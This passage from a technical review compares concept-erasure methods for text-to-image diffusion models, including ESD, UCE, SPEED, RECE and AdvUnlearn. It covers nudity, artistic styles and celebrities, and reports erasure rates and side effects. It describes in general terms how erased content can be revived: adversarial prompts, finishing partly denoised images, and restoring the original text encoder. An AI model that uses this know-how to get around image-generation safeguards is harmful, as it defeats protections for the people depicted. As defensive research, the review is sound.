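SalUn trains only the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept. It selects them by gradient, which measures how strongly the loss on that concept responds to each weight, and leaves weights with gradients below a threshold unchanged. This doesn't protect related concepts, probably because they depend on many of the same weights. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) erased four animals and castles, one at a time. SalUn removed the target from 94% of pictures and ESD from 81%. For generating related concepts, SalUn scored 58 and ESD 81, on a scale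 where the original model scores 100. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar effect with nudity, where SalUn suppressed harmless body parts more than sexual ones.

### Damage to related concepts

Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, tested the problem with dog breeds and with flower and bird species. They erased nine breeds and species, one at a time, and used classifiers to check whether the model could still draw the five most similar to each. The table averages their results over the nine targets. Receler adds small eraser modules and trains them to withstand adversarial prompts.

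| Method | Target erased | Five closest relatives still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 21% |
| Receler | 100% | 2% |
| Concept Ablation | 63% | 69% |
| SPM | 70% | 78% |
| FADE | 99.9% | 93% |

ESD erased the Welsh springer spaniel completely, but only 20% of its pictures of the closest breeds were still recognisable. The damage depended on how similar a concept was to the erased one. Pictures began to deteriorate at a CLIP similarity of about 78% with ESD and about 90% with SPM.

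FADE is Thakral and colleagues' own method, and it protects the relatives explicitly. It first generates pictures of many concepts, averages their image features, and picks the concepts most similar to the target. These form the set $A$. It then trains an adapter with three losses. The first keeps the predictions for the relatives where they were:

$$L_{\text{adj}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert^2$$

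The second, $L_{\text{guid}}=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\varnothing)\rVert^2$, draws the target concept towards a neutral prediction. The third is

$$L_{\text{er}}=\max\bigl(0,\;d_A-d_c+\delta\bigr)$$

where $d_A$ is the average squared distance from the new prediction for the target to the original predictions for its relatives, and $d_c$ is the distance to the original predictions for the target itself. This loss reaches zero once the new prediction is closer to the relatives by a margin $\delta$. A prompt for the erased spaniel should then give something nearer to other dogs than to that spaniel.

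All three losses matter. Without the first, FADE erased the spaniel from only 25% of pictures instead of 99.6%, and recognition of the relatives fell from 93% to 80%. Thakral and colleagues take this as evidence that the first loss protects the relatives, but removing it hurt erasure far more.

FADE's lead is probably smaller than the table suggests, since its training protects the same related concepts that the test checks. Forty human participants, who judged both erasure and retention, also saw a smaller difference. Thakral and colleagues combined the two judgments with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. FADE scored 59, Concept Ablation and SPM each scored 49, and ESD scored 38. With classifiers as judges, FADE had scored between 94.6 and 98.6 on every target.

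Wang and colleagues argue that some damage is unavoidable. They represent a concept as a region of the denoiser's cross-attention activations, and define $\kappa$ as the fraction of the target's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the concept still appears, and $\gamma$ the average shift in the activations for other concepts. Their theorem is

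$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the probability of generating a concept can change as the activations move. If the regions overlap at all, perfect erasure with no side effects is impossible.

This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that erasure must shift every activation in the target's region by some minimum amount, whatever the prompt. The bound wouldn't apply to an edit that moved the activations for "horse" but left nearby ones for "donkey" unchanged. So the theorem explains why crude edits cause damage, but it doesn't rule out that a sufficiently precise edit could avoid it.

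The experiments are stronger evidence about existing methods. None of the 13 methods Wang and colleagues tested removed the target from more than 90% of pictures while scoring above 80 on related concepts. The most thorough fine-tuning method, STEREO, which trains against prompts that bring the concept back, scored only 18 on related concepts. Its score was 32 after erasing castles, which overlap little with other concepts, and 2 after erasing dogs, which overlap most. The pattern was weaker in a second set of five targets, where the average score of four methods fell only from 65 to 59 as overlap increased.

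Neither FADE nor SPM was among the 13 methods. If FADE's figures held up in this test, FADE would be an exception to the pattern. The test also covers only animals and castles, so it can't show how much erasing nudity must damage pictures of clothed people.

### Training on matched pairs of images

Even when an edit preserves related concepts, it can change the rest of the picture. A prompt that used to give a naked person by a window may now give an empty room. *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* avoids this by not editing the weights. PAIR (Paired Erasing), which Kim and colleagues published in February 2026, edits them but shows the model what the safe version of each scene should look like.

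It begins by generating 1,100 nude images. An image-editing model puts clothes on each person, and the program keeps the 1,000 pairs that match best in layout. Let $c$ stand for the caption and image of the unsafe version, $r$ for those of the safe version, and $z_t$ for the unsafe image with noise added. The target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,r)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,r)\bigr]$$

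This is ESD's formula with the safe version in place of the empty prompt. A second phase of training uses only text, so the edit also works without example images. PAIR trains an adapter with 0.05% as many weights as the model. It initializes the adapter to act along directions that affect the unsafe images strongly and the safe ones weakly.

Kim and colleagues used structural similarity to measure how much of the original layout survived. This metric compares two images region by region and here has a maximum of 100.

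| Method | Prompts that still give nudity | Under three adversarial tests | COCO FID | COCO CLIPScore | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 51.0% | 71–100% | 17.56 | 26.48 | – |
| ESD | 8.0% | 13–67% | 18.65 | 25.32 | 74.6 |
| SPM | 25.0% | 40–71% | 18.15 | 26.35 | 80.7 |
| PAIR | 2.7% | 7–20% | 16.93 | 25.10 | 75.1 |

PAIR removed more nudity than ESD, both with ordinary prompts and under attack. The evidence that it preserves the picture better is weak, since it leads ESD by only half a point on structural similarity and has the lowest CLIPScore in the table. Structural similarity is also a poor measure here because it compares each picture with the original nude one, so a method can score higher by leaving the nudity in. This helps to explain SPM's high score.

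In a comparison of four methods, 50 people chose PAIR's picture as the best 49% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They were told to put removing nudity first and keeping the scene second, so PAIR may have won mainly on removal. The evidence for preservation is clearer with Van Gogh's style. PAIR and ESD both removed the style from at least 99% of pictures, and PAIR scored 83.6 to ESD's 74.3 on a measure that compares the content of two images and is less sensitive to style.

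### Whether the concept is gone or only avoided

An edited model that no longer draws a church on request may have lost the ability to draw one, or only the link between the word and the image. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first case removal and the second avoidance in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They applied seven erasure methods to ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, then tried several ways of bringing each concept back.

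One test used optimised inputs. Another ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps on the original model and the rest on the edited model. A third added extra noise during generation, which allows the process to reach images it would normally miss. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and the last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the concept. Task Vector trains the model to produce more of the concept, then changes the weights in the opposite direction.

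| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all five look almost equally successful. The other tests show that both versions of ESD leave much of the concept in place, especially ESD-x, which changes only how the prompt acts. This contradicts the claim in the original ESD paper that users can't get around the erasure even if they have the weights. Gandikota and Bau worked on both that paper and the later study.

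A half-made picture already contains some of the concept, so a recognisable result can come partly from the starting picture. But with the same starting pictures, results were recognisable 55% of the time with ESD-x and 3% with gradient ascent, so much of the difference must come from the edited models.

The methods that came closest to removing the concept also damaged unrelated concepts the most. They tended to replace the erased concept with one alternative, while ESD's replacements varied more. Lu and colleagues see this as a further sign that ESD disrupts the prompt's guidance and leaves the underlying knowledge intact.

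No single test was enough to show whether a concept had been erased. STEREO withstood the extra noise almost completely but often finished a partly generated picture of the erased concept. For some prompts, the noise brought back a church when optimised inputs had failed. The study did not test abstract concepts such as violence, which could behave differently.

Whether avoidance is enough depends on who controls the model. Someone typing prompts into a website can't supply a partly denoised latent or change the sampling rule, so ESD may be adequate there against ordinary requests. Anyone with the weights can do both and also train the model further.

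## Unified Concept Editing and its successors: computing new weights in seconds

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights over many training steps, whereas Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates the new weights with a formula. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues applied it to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which hold about 2% of the denoiser's weights. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues) reports that Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) took 62 minutes to edit the model on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, and UCE took 1.2 seconds.

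### Turning an edit into a least-squares problem

In a cross-attention layer, the vector for "nudity" affects the picture only through its key and value. If new matrices give "nudity" the same key and value that the old matrices gave to a harmless anchor, the layer processes the two identically.

Let $W_0$ be one of the original matrices and $W$ its replacement. The vectors $c_i$ stand for the concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ for their anchors and $p_j$ for the retained concepts. UCE looks for the matrix that minimises

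$$\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert Wp_j-W_0p_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum measures how far the erased concepts still are from their anchors, and the second how far the retained concepts have moved. Both are sums of squares of linear expressions in $W$, so the total has the shape of a bowl, and the derivative is zero at the bottom:

$$\sum_i(Wc_i-W_0c_i^*)\,c_i^\top+\sum_j(Wp_j-W_0p_j)\,p_j^\top=0$$

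Moving every term with $W$ to one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the answer directly:

$$W=\Bigl(\sum_i W_0c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_j W_0p_jp_j^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\sum_j p_jp_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The text encoder produces all the vectors in the formula, so the only inputs are lists of words. Because no term depends on an image, a noise level or the denoiser's output, UCE needs no images or gradient training. It applies the formula once to each key and value matrix.

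The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a short list isn't enough. Later versions of the formula therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix inside the second bracket and the same multiple of $W_0$ inside the first. This amounts to a third penalty, on any change to $W$.

The anchor depends on the purpose. Gandikota and colleagues used "art" for an artist's style and the empty prompt for nudity. They also used the formula to reduce bias, by adding a little of "female" to the target output for a profession such as "sheriff". A single edit can combine all of these. On a scale where 0 means equal numbers of men and women and 1 means only one sex, the pictures of 35 professions scored 0.67 before editing, 0.22 after an edit for bias alone and 0.27 after a combined edit.

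### What the basic formula achieves

UCE works best on objects. Gandikota and colleagues repeated the ten-object test from the ESD paper without listing any concepts to retain. The classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures on average, about a fifth of ESD's figure. Accuracy on the other nine objects, which ESD had greatly reduced, was 79.8%, slightly above the original model's. Recognition of churches, the hardest object for ESD to erase, fell to 8.4%. When UCE erased all ten classes together, the classifier still recognised 4.0% of them, and the CLIPScore on COCO captions hardly changed.

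Nudity is harder to erase. UCE reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P by 49%, and ESD reduced them by 64% in the same test. Gong and colleagues measured larger reductions, 71% for UCE and 81% for ESD. UCE did about as well as ESD-x, which also changes only the cross-attention layers.

The formula also degrades the model's output when it erases too many concepts. Gandikota and colleagues erased some of a set of 1,000 artists and listed the rest as retained. Up to 100 erasures did little harm, with COCO CLIPScore falling from 31.32 to 30.08 and FID rising from 14.49 to 15.09. At 500 erasures, CLIPScore was 21.06 and FID was 72.40. The researchers suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. The least-squares formula may also be a cause, because it has to compromise whenever erased and retained concepts overlap.

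### Why overlapping concepts force a compromise

An example in two dimensions makes the compromise visible. Suppose the original matrix is the identity, so that every vector initially stays as it is. The edit should send $c=(1,0)$ to zero and retain $p_1=(0.6,0.8)$ and $p_2=(0,1)$. The vector $p_1$ overlaps with $c$, as a related concept would, while $p_2$ is at right angles to it. The formula gives

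$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&1.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&1.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.24\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows where this matrix sends the three vectors, along with the results of some other edits. The "exact" edits must leave the retained vectors unchanged.

| Edit | $c=(1,0)$ | $p_1=(0.6,0.8)$ | $p_2=(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, retaining both | (0.18, 0) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.24, 1) |
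| Least squares, retained vectors at a tenth of the weight | (0.02, 0) | (0.24, 0.8) | (0.29, 1) |
| Exact, retaining both | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Exact, retaining only $p_2$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Exact, retaining only $p_1$ | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 1) |

Least squares leaves $c$ with 18% of its length and also moves both retained vectors, even though $p_2$ shares no component with $c$. The formula restores part of what $p_1$ loses by adding some of the second coordinate to the first. This changes $p_2$ because it also has a second coordinate. Reducing the weight on the retained vectors erases $c$ almost entirely but moves both of them further.

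Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, turned this into a theorem. They compare least squares to fitting a line through scattered points, where the best line need not pass through any of them. With a single erased concept $c$ and its anchor $c^*$, write $N$ for the matrix whose inverse appears in UCE's formula. The change to the weights is then

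$$\Delta W=W_0(c^*-c)\,c^\top N^{-1}$$

Multiplying this by any vector gives a multiple of $W_0(c^*-c)$, so the edit pushes every concept along the same line, and only the distance differs. For a retained concept $p$,

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W p\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W c\rVert}=\frac{\lvert c^\top N^{-1}p\rvert}{c^\top N^{-1}c}$$

The right-hand side measures how much $p$ overlaps with $c$ after $N$ rescales the space. If this overlap is at least $\lambda$, the retained concept moves at least $\lambda$ times as far as the erased one. In the example, the ratio is 0.3/0.82, or 37%, for $p_1$ and 29% for $p_2$.

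*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and offers a proof that the retained concepts always move. This claim is too strong because the proof omits the case in which erased and retained vectors are at right angles. For example, if $p_2$ is the only retained vector, least squares gives the same result as the exact edit and $p_2$ stays where it is. Real concepts are rarely at right angles, so some movement is still the normal outcome.

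### Editing only in unused directions

The exact edits in the table rely on a null space, here the set of directions at right angles to every retained vector. If each row of $\Delta W$ lies in this null space, $\Delta W$ maps every retained vector to zero, so the new matrix gives exactly the same output for those vectors as the old one.

Zhang and colleagues' method, double projections, builds such an edit from the part of $c$ that the retained vectors can't account for. Call that part $r$. The change to the weights is

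$$\Delta W=\frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,r^\top}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

If $r$ isn't zero, the edit moves none of the retained vectors, because $r$ is orthogonal to all of them, and it moves the erased concept exactly onto its anchor, because $r \cdot c = \lVert r\rVert^2$. In the example, the two retained vectors already span the plane, so $r$ is zero and no edit is possible.

Concepts outside the retained list can change more than they do under least squares. The size of $\Delta W$ is inversely proportional to the length of $r$, so erasing a concept that closely resembles the retained ones takes a large change, which also affects everything outside the list. Retaining only $p_1$ moves $p_2$ by 0.75, three times as far as least squares does.

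The method uses its other projection to choose the anchor. The developer names several safe concepts, and the program picks the point closest to $c$ among all their weighted sums, which usually makes the edit smaller. Zhang and colleagues used one anchor in their main tests, so those results mostly measure the effect of the null-space constraint. In a trial on the newer FLUX model, erasing "church" with both "tower" and "factory" as safe concepts left 3% of churches recognisable, compared with 12% for "factory" alone.

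The following averages are for ten objects and five painters' styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The falls are in percentage points.

| Method | Erased object recognised | Fall for the other objects | Erased style recognised | Fall for the other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 85.9% | – | 79.5% | – |
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 | 21.0% | 8.8 |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 | 14.5% | 1.1 |
| Double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 | 11.7% | 0.5 |

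Much of UCE's deficit on erased objects arises because its software edits only the last word fragment of a name. Zhang and colleagues tried to erase golf balls by mapping "golf ball" to "sphere". The edit effectively turned "golf ball" into "golf sphere", and 56% of the pictures still showed a golf ball. "Cassette player" caused a similar problem. On the other eight objects, the two methods performed nearly the same, with the erased object still recognisable in 1.3% of pictures for UCE and 0.8% for double projections. Double projections has a clearer lead in preservation, which fell by an average of 1.9 points on those eight edits, against 5.0 for UCE.

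Retained concepts change after the edit, although in theory they shouldn't. The theoretical guarantee covers only the vector for each concept as the developer listed it. In a real prompt, the text encoder adds information about a word's position and mixes in some of the surrounding words, so "church" in the middle of a sentence has a slightly different vector from "church" alone. The edit still acts on that difference, which changes the output.

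### Choosing what to retain

A longer list of retained concepts protects more concepts but leaves less room to edit. If the retained vectors span $k$ of the 768 dimensions, the null space has $768-k$ dimensions, so a list of several hundred varied concepts can use up most of the space. Implementations avoid this by ignoring the directions in which the retained vectors vary least. The edit then changes the retained concepts slightly, by an amount that depends on the strongest ignored direction. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary null-space edit preserved other concepts well with a short list but less well as the list grew.

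Their method, SPEED, prepares the list in three steps:

1. It calculates an edit that only erases, with no protection, and measures how far this would move each candidate. It keeps only the candidates that would move more than average, since the rest need little protection.
2. It adds slightly altered copies of the remaining vectors. To keep their meaning similar, it alters them in the direction to which $W_0$ responds least. It then filters these copies in the same way.
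3. It fixes the outputs for the empty prompt and for the marker that opens every prompt, because every generation uses both.

SPEED also edits only the value matrices. Li and colleagues found that editing the keys as well hardly improved erasure and did more damage to other styles.

They tested the steps by erasing Van Gogh's style from a model and comparing its pictures in four other painters' styles with the original model's. A plain null-space edit gave an average FID of 50.4. Fixing the two constant outputs lowered it to 48.2, filtering the list lowered it to 38.0, and adding altered copies lowered it to 29.4. When the copies were altered randomly instead, the FID was 32.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better choice of what to protect.

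The advantage is greatest with long lists of targets. In the next test, Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once, then used a face classifier to check whether the model could still generate them and 100 others it was meant to keep. FID measures how much 1,000 COCO pictures from the edited model differ from the original model's.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | COCO FID | COCO CLIPScore | Editing time |
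|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90.2% | 89.7% | – | 26.53 | – |
| Concept Ablation | 42.9% | 58.8% | 235.3 | 14.93 | 9,000 s |
| UCE | 0.0% | 20.9% | 185.5 | 13.49 | 2.1 s |
| MACE | 4.8% | 80.2% | 50.4 | 24.80 | 1,736 s |
| SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% | 45.0 | 26.22 | 5.0 s |

Li and colleagues advertise a 350-fold speedup for SPEED, but this is relative to MACE, which has to train an adapter for every celebrity. UCE is faster than SPEED, but the edited model's CLIPScore is 13.49, which means that its pictures have almost nothing to do with their captions.

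This collapse is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that UCE could erase 100 artists safely. In Li and colleagues' test, erasing just ten celebrities raised UCE's COCO FID to 83.8. The lists of retained concepts may explain part of the difference, since the earlier experiment protected at least 900 artists while erasing up to 100, and this one protected 100 celebrities. If so, whether UCE can erase concepts safely depends on the retained list as well as the number of targets.

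The 85.5% figure for retained celebrities also makes SPEED look better than it is, because the edit protected those same 100 people. The COCO results are better evidence because those captions were not on the protected list. SPEED's CLIPScore fell by only 0.31 on them.

SPEED's lead is smaller when there are few targets. When only Snoopy was erased, pictures of Pikachu had an FID of 16.8 with SPEED and 19.1 with UCE. When Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob were erased too, the figures were 21.4 and 29.2. Thirty participants looked at samples of SPEED's pictures of the three erased characters and judged the character gone in 98.5% of cases, so its lower FID doesn't come from incomplete erasure.

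### Erasing what the first edit leaves behind

In the worked example, the edited matrix still responds weakly to $c$. Real edits leave similar residues, through which an input other than the original word can bring the concept back. Gong and colleagues' method, Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE), searches for these residues and erases them too.

RECE starts by erasing "nudity" with UCE. It then solves another least-squares problem to find the vector that the edited matrices map closest to the original matrices' output for "nudity". It erases that vector with UCE's formula and repeats the process. Every step has a closed-form solution, so the procedure takes 3.4 seconds.

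Erasing each new vector without restriction noticeably damaged unrelated pictures. RECE therefore penalises the vector's length, because a shorter vector adds less to the sums in UCE's formula and so erasing it changes the weights less. Gong and colleagues also stopped after three rounds, since vectors from later rounds no longer produced nude pictures and erasing them would have caused damage for no benefit.

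The comparison of the methods on I2P counts exposed body parts, and the table separates breasts, genitals and buttocks from feet, bellies and armpits. FID again compares COCO pictures with the original model's, and the attack success rate is the average over three kinds of adversarial prompt.

| Method | Breasts, genitals, buttocks | Feet, bellies, armpits | COCO FID | COCO CLIPScore | Attack success rate | Editing time |
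|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 304 | 342 | – | 31.33 | – | – |
| ESD-u | 33 | 88 | 3.73 | 30.45 | 66% | 3,720 s |
| Concept Ablation | 30 | 65 | 7.87 | 31.16 | 50% | 1,400 s |
| UCE | 75 | 111 | 1.82 | 31.26 | 64% | 1.2 s |
| RECE | 18 | 48 | 2.82 | 30.95 | 48% | 3.4 s |

RECE removed 94% of the sexual body parts, compared with 75% for UCE, and changed the COCO pictures only slightly more than UCE did. Like ActErase, it also suppressed harmless body parts almost as thoroughly as sexual ones, removing 86% of the feet, bellies and armpits.

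The average attack success rate combines very different results. RECE reduced the rate to 13% for an attack that works without access to the model, compared with 33% for UCE. For two attacks that use the model's weights, the rate was still about 65%, compared with about 80% for UCE. RECE is therefore much more useful for a company that keeps its weights private than for an open model.

The edit also removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. The count of exposed female breasts and genitals fell from 204 to 8, and the male count fell from 56 to 10, so the male share of the total rose from about a fifth to more than half. The likely cause is that erasing the word "nudity" removes what the model associates with it, which is mostly naked women. When Gong and colleagues prompted the original model with "nudity" alone, they counted 89 female body parts and one male one in 60 pictures.

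A similar search also improves SPEED. In Li and colleagues' tests on I2P, NudeNet flagged nudity for 24% of prompts after UCE, 20% after SPEED and 14% after RECE. Adding RECE's search to SPEED lowered its rate from 20% to 10% on I2P and from 75% to 45% on the hardest adversarial test, and the edit still took only 4.5 seconds. The rest of SPEED's method added little against nudity, because the only retained concept in this test was the empty prompt and the filter had nothing to select.

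*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, July 2026) introduces PARSE (Preservation aware Adaptive Ranked Subspace Expansion), which combines a search for residues with automatic choice of the retained concepts. Other methods take their concept lists from people, language models or CLIP similarity. PARSE instead runs every entry in the text encoder's vocabulary through the denoiser and records how it changes the noise prediction relative to an empty prompt. Entries that change the prediction in much the same way as the target become candidates for erasure.

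A classifier then checks stored pictures for each candidate and drops candidates whose pictures don't reliably show the target. If the target is "apple", "fruit" may steer the denoiser similarly, but many pictures of fruit contain no apples, so PARSE retains "fruit". Everything PARSE doesn't erase counts as retained.

PARSE next removes from the erased directions any part they share with the retained ones, and projects what is left out of the value vectors. It then searches for a vector that still brings the target back. If enough of this vector lies outside both the retained and the already erased directions, PARSE adds that part to the erased ones and repeats the process. Unlike RECE, it can therefore leave a residue in place when erasing it would harm a retained concept.

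The vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder has about 49,000 entries, far more than the 768 dimensions available. As the worked example shows, protecting every entry exactly would make any edit impossible, so the calculation needs a smaller set of main directions to represent the retained words. The preparation also takes much longer than the edit. Generating even one picture per entry, at two seconds each, would take about 27 hours, but a developer has to do this only once per model and can reuse the results for every target.

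Saha and colleagues report that PARSE resists attacks on nudity, styles and objects without sacrificing utility. They also propose a single score for comparing methods, the Balanced Erasure Utility Score:

$$\text{BEUS}=\frac{2ab}{a+b},\qquad a=1-\frac{\text{ASR}}{100},\qquad b=\frac{1}{1+\log(1+\text{FID})}$$

ASR is the attack success rate in percent. The logarithm makes the scale hard to read. With an FID of 15 and natural logarithms, a model that resists every attack scores 0.42 and one that fails against half of them scores 0.35. A reader could easily miss a serious difference in safety when the scores are this close, so ASR and FID are more informative than the combined score.

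### Larger models and sparse edits

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose key and value matrices contain 19 million weights, compared with 340 million in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) found that UCE and SPEED erase much less on SDXL. After edits to erase Van Gogh's style, a CLIP classifier still recognised it in 86% of UCE's pictures and 92% of SPEED's. Novello and Tonello think that the larger matrices store each concept redundantly, so a least-squares edit that spreads tiny changes across all the weights has little effect.

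Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty to UCE's objective equal to a constant times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. This penalty favours matrices with many zeros. It also has sharp corners, so no single formula gives the minimum, and SPACE works towards it in repeated steps. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce UCE's objective and then moves every weight $w$ closer to zero by a fixed amount $\alpha$:

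$$w\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{sign}(w)\,\max(\lvert w\rvert-\alpha,\,0)$$

Any weight smaller than $\alpha$ becomes exactly zero. A thousand steps take under two minutes on an RTX 5090 GPU, while Concept Ablation took 17 minutes on the same machine. Between 80% and 90% of the weights in the edited matrices become zero, which reduces the matrices' storage by about 70%.

On SDXL, SPACE reduced the number of I2P pictures with exposed body parts from 61 to 16, compared with 23 for RECE, 37 for UCE and 51 for SPEED. SPACE also did well on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, as measured by the share of pictures with nudity.

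| Method | I2P nudity prompts | Adversarial set A | Adversarial set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.9% | 98.2% | 71.6% |
| UCE | 39.4% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| SPEED | 47.9% | 54.7% | 57.0% |
| RECE | 17.6% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| SPACE, medium | 21.1% | 27.7% | 14.1% |
| SPACE, strong | 2.8% | 24.5% | 6.3% |

RECE and the medium version of SPACE perform about equally. The strong version of SPACE removes far more nudity on ordinary prompts, but it also pushes more weights to zero, whether or not they relate to nudity. SPACE's penalty applies to the whole weight matrix, not just the change, so it prunes the model as well as editing it.

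Erasing one artist's style can also damage others. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh from SDXL, recognition of his style fell from 100% to 72%. Recognition of Picasso fell from 100% to 58%, and of Warhol from 98% to 74%, although the edit wasn't supposed to affect either. Picasso's style was damaged more than the target's, yet they describe this result as the best balance between erasure and preservation. UCE had little effect on Picasso or Warhol, but it also barely erased Van Gogh. The damage is also unpredictable, since erasing Monet along with Van Gogh left recognition of Picasso at 92%.

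A lighter penalty avoids some of this. On Juggernaut XL, a model derived from SDXL, the weakest setting reduced the number of pictures with nudity from 78 to 48, compared with 55 for UCE, and changed harmless pictures no more than UCE did. The strongest setting reduced the number to 19 but nearly tripled the measured change to harmless pictures.

### Concepts without names, and paths around the text

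All of these edits start from a word or phrase. This works well for a celebrity or cartoon character, whose name covers nearly every request. It works much less well for violence, because a prompt can describe a violent scene in countless ways, and any description missing from the list of edited phrases may still produce one. Li and colleagues also caution that they haven't properly tested abstract concepts such as freedom, or combinations such as "a blue cat". Editing a combination requires changing two words when they're used together while leaving each word intact, and a linear formula that handles one vector at a time isn't well suited to this.

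The edits also change only the weights that control how the denoiser responds to text, leaving the other 98%, including the layers that draw bodies and faces, unchanged. ESD-x has the same restriction and could often finish a half-made picture of an erased concept. UCE and its successors probably share this weakness, which matters most for image-editing tools, where the uploaded picture can supply much of the content missing from the prompt.

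Fast editing makes mistakes in the list easier to correct. A company that missed a synonym can add it and recalculate the weights from the original model within seconds, whereas ESD would need another hour of training. But each addition uses some of the same 768 dimensions, and the experiments with artists and celebrities show that a model can deteriorate abruptly once the list gets too long.

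## Retraining the text encoder: AdvUnlearn, DES and SAGE

Editing the cross-attention matrices changes how the denoiser processes a prompt's vectors. A developer can instead retrain the text encoder, which changes the vectors themselves, and leave the denoiser as it is. Like other edits to the weights, this adds no computation to generation.

### AdvUnlearn: training against prompts that revive the concept

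Many edits that work on ordinary prompts fail on adversarial ones. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial prompts brought nudity back in 73% of cases after Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) had been used to remove it. The paper's method, AdvUnlearn, uses adversarial training, a technique from image classification. It repeatedly searches for inputs on which the current model fails and trains the model on them.

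Each of the 1,000 training steps has an inner and an outer part. The inner search looks for an altered version of the concept's prompt, $c^*$, with which the current model still produces the concept. The outer update then changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\tilde c)\rVert^2\right]$$

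The first term is ESD's loss with $c^*$ in place of the concept's name. The second penalises any difference between the noise predictions of the new model and a frozen copy of the original on harmless prompts $\tilde c$. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term.

The researchers arrived at this design after simpler versions failed. The table gives their results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

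| Training | Part retrained | Attack success rate | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with the inner search | Denoiser | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

Adding the inner search to ESD made the model harder to attack but visibly degraded its harmless pictures. The term for harmless prompts repaired the pictures but lost most of the added protection. Zhang and colleagues achieved both a low attack success rate and a tolerable FID only when they moved the training to the text encoder. Even then, CLIPScore (here the plain cosine similarity between prompt and picture) fell from 0.311 to 0.290.

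They also chose the text encoder because it has fewer weights than the denoiser, so training converges faster, and because earlier research had found that it controls much of a picture's content. A retrained encoder can also be used in other models. The one they retrained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the attack success rate on version 1.5 from 96% to 16% without further training. It was less effective in two models that hobbyists had derived from Stable Diffusion, where the rate fell from 90% to 61% and from 83% to 43%.

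This portability also makes the safeguard easy to remove. The denoiser still has everything it learned, and the original text encoder can be downloaded publicly, so anyone with the weights can put the old encoder back.

AdvUnlearn's safety depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. It uses 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", and a language model first removes any that might lead to nudity. Without this filter, the attack success rate was 38% instead of 21%. Raising the weight $\gamma$, which defaults to 0.3, improves utility but weakens safety. At 0.1, the attack success rate was 13% and CLIPScore was 0.282, and at 0.7 they were 37% and 0.300.

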